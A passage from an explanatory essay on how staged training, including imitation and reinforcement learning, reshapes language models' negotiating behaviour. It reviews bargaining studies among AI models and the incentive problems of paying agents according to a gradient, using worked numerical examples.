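Language models are usually trained in several stages. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then often goes through reinforcement learning. Within each stage, a single objective can still shape all the weights, but the objective of a later stage need not take earlier objectives into account.

The earlier network, which returns u times its first input plus v times its second, illustrates this. Suppose the first stage teaches it to return 3 for the inputs (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), so u = 3 and v = 0. The second stage has one example, which requires 5 for (1, 1). Gradient descent raises both weights equally until u = 4 and v = 1. The network now gets the new example right and both old ones wrong by 1, for a total squared error of 2. Training on all three examples together would give u = 3.67 and v = 0.67,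 with a total squared error of 1.33.

The first objective had no influence on the second stage because the gradient contained no term for it, so the extra error did not come from a bargaining failure. Part of the earlier learning remained, since the gap between u and v is still 3. The second stage's gradient had no component that would change it.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measured how earlier training fared in a real model. They built a simulated market where a buyer and a seller each have a secret limit price and exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds. They then trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an openly available language model. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of another model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiating with itself. In the next stage, reinforcement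 learning, they negotiated against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose weights stayed fixed. The model being trained negotiated each scenario eight times, and training strengthened what it did in the negotiations that scored above the average of the eight.

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning largely undid this. These are some of the results against GPT-4.1:

| | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
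|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model as buyer: share of the gain in completed deals | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Larger model as seller: worthwhile deals completed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Smaller model as seller: sales below its limit when no deal could benefit both | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The pattern held against o3-mini as well as GPT-4.1. The trainees had not faced o3-mini, another OpenAI model, in training. Against it, the smaller model's share as a buyer rose from 11.2 to 36.1 per cent and then fell to 11.6. Its sales below its own limit fell from 4.0 to 0.25 per cent and then rose to 6.5 per cent, higher than before any training. The larger model almost never made such sales at any stage.

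Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. It gave up to 1 point for the trainee's share of the gain and up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers. Walking away earned nothing for the share, even when no good deal existed, and neither did accepting a losing deal. The reward therefore encouraged closing deals and did not directly discourage bad ones.

This explanation fits the larger model as a seller. After reinforcement learning, it completed 99.0 per cent of worthwhile deals and kept 40.2 per cent of the gain in each, an average of 39.8 per cent per negotiation. Its more selective predecessor could have averaged at most about 39 per cent.

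The explanation doesn't fit the smaller model as a buyer. After imitation, that model completed 69.8 per cent of worthwhile deals and kept 40.8 per cent of the gain on those, which averages 28.5 per cent across all worthwhile deals. After reinforcement learning, it kept only 20.4 per cent, so its average could not have been higher than that even if it had closed every deal. It became worse at something it was directly rewarded for. The points for valid commands may have mattered more, or the model may have learned poorly.

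The reinforcement learning objective even included a penalty for drifting away from the model that imitation had produced. In the network with two weights, a similar penalty of the right strength on changes to u and v could recover the joint solution exactly. In the language models, the penalty was either too weak to preserve the better bargaining or acted on other aspects of the models' behaviour.

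Behaviour may have returned roughly to where it started because the new reward favoured the same quick agreements that the original model tended to make, or because the original habits persisted under a thin layer of imitation and resurfaced. Bergemann and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning directly on the original model, which would help to separate these explanations. In either case, the experiment gives no sign that the learned selectivity resisted the new objective. The study was a pilot with two model sizes and one training opponent, and it measured behaviour, not whether any component acted to preserve itself.

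### Language models that bargain with each other

Separate models that negotiate with each other have no shared loss unless an engineer supplies one. Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament among five models from 2025, which received the same instructions apart from their roles and limit prices. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the products.

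The models completed most of the worthwhile deals, with average rates across all opponents ranging from 86.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer to 98.0 per cent for OpenAI's o3 as a buyer. In the standard example with uniform values, the best procedure that needs no subsidy completes only 56 per cent of worthwhile trades, so the models might seem to be exempt from the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

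But secrecy did less harm in this market. For a second-hand item listed at $100, the simulator drew the seller's minimum from between $30 and $45 and the buyer's maximum from between $20 and $105. A fixed price of $45 would suit every seller and every buyer whose maximum was above that. Without any negotiation, it would capture about 98 per cent of the gain available to a planner who knew both limits. High completion rates are therefore weak evidence about how well the models handle private information.

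The models still competed intensely over how to divide the gain. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions, ending with 77.0 per cent of the gain and completing 95.6 per cent of worthwhile deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it kept only 24.3 per cent of the gain and closed the fewest deals. Two copies of o3 also split the gain unevenly despite having the same weights, with the seller taking 67.7 per cent.

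Some models in the tournament also accepted deals that hurt them, which the theorem assumes parties never do. When no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5 per cent of its negotiations with o3 as the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 per cent.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared bargainers with a hypothetical planner who knew every player's private values. Three players each held ten chips of each colour and had nine turns to propose trades. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours. If a red chip was worth $0.90 to one player and $0.20 to another, the second could trade it to the first for a green chip, creating $0.70 of value. Qian and colleagues calculated the planner's result as the best possible allocation that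 left no player worse off.

In the game with two colours, the most successful players were programs that updated their beliefs about the other players' values after each acceptance or refusal. They made aggressive offers that others often rejected, and they captured 74 per cent of the planner's gain. GPT-4o did about as well as the 216 human participants, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Both models mostly proposed cautious trades that were easy to accept. The models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that even programs built to bargain missed about a quarter of the gain.

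Neither study shows what happens when two language models learn to bargain against each other. Bergemann and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 fixed partly to prevent both sides from adapting to each other and settling on bad strategies. The small networks that learned to shade their bids did train together and lost about a sixth of the possible gain.

### Paying agents the gradient

If separate agents ignore their effects on one another, an engineer could try to correct this with incentives based on the same kind of derivatives that backpropagation computes inside a network. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2025) proposes such a system. A program called the Planner defines a loss for the whole group. After the agents choose actions, the Planner computes how a small change to each action would affect the loss and sends each agent the negative of that derivative as an incentive. The agents then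 adjust their actions. The first version of the paper claimed that this makes cooperation each agent's best strategy whatever the others do.

Suppose two agents share a target of producing 3 units in total. The shared loss is (3 − x₁ − x₂)², and producing x₁ and x₂ costs the agents x₁² and x₂²/2, which only they know. The Planner can see both outputs, so it can set a price of 2(3 − x₁ − x₂) per extra unit without knowing the costs. Each agent increases its output until its marginal cost equals the price. The price settles at 1.5, with outputs of 0.75 and 1.5. The shared loss plus both costs is then 2.25, the lowest possible total.

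This is a real achievement, since the Planner never learns the costs. Whether the agents will behave this way depends on what exactly the Planner pays them:

- The first version of the paper writes the agent's payoff as the gradient itself, minus the cost of effort. Taken literally, this rewards failure. The gradient is 6 when nobody produces anything and 0 when the group hits its target.
- Suppose the Planner pays the final price for every unit. The first agent can then gain by producing less, because scarcity raises the price. If it cuts its output to 0.6 and the second agent responds to the new price, the price rises to 1.6 and the first agent's profit rises from 0.5625 to 0.6. The total loss rises to 2.28.
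- Grassi's proof adds up the gradient over the agent's whole change in output, so that each small increase earns the price at that moment. With the other agent's output fixed, this does align the agent with the group. But the payment depends on timing. The first agent earns 3.94 for its 0.75 units if it produces them before the second agent starts, and 1.69 if it produces them afterwards.

Paying agents according to the gradient can also require a subsidy. Suppose the group's gain is x₁ times x₂ and both outputs rise from 0 to 1. With the other agent's output held at 1, each agent is responsible for the whole gain of 1, so the Planner owes them 2 in total for a gain of 1. This imbalance doesn't matter inside a neural network because no payments are made.

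A revised version of the paper makes the weaker claim that no agent gains by changing its action once the group has reached the best plan. It does not claim that agents would report private facts truthfully. It also proves that the group reaches the best plan through small simultaneous steps if the combined loss is convex. In simulations with 100 identical agents, the combined loss was 9.1 times lower than when each agent paid its own cost and an equal share of the group's loss. Where the loss was not convex, the agents stopped at a point where it was 62 per cent above the lowest possible. These simulations show that the prices are correct when agents respond as intended. Grassi does not analyse agents who might refuse to take part or who time their actions to collect more.

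The Planner can compute the gradient only because it wrote the shared loss and can observe every action. The buyer and seller are a harder case because the gain from their trade is v − c, so the derivative of the loss with respect to trading depends on two numbers they keep secret. The Planner would have to ask for v and c, or infer them from how the parties respond to a price, and either party could lie or change its response to mislead the Planner. The software that trains a neural network avoids this problem because it can read every weight and change the weights itself.

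The revised paper leaves the problem of agents who do report private facts to later work and suggests payments based on each agent's expected effect on the others. For the buyer and seller, such payments lead to the agreement they could sign before learning their values, but either might later want to back out of it.
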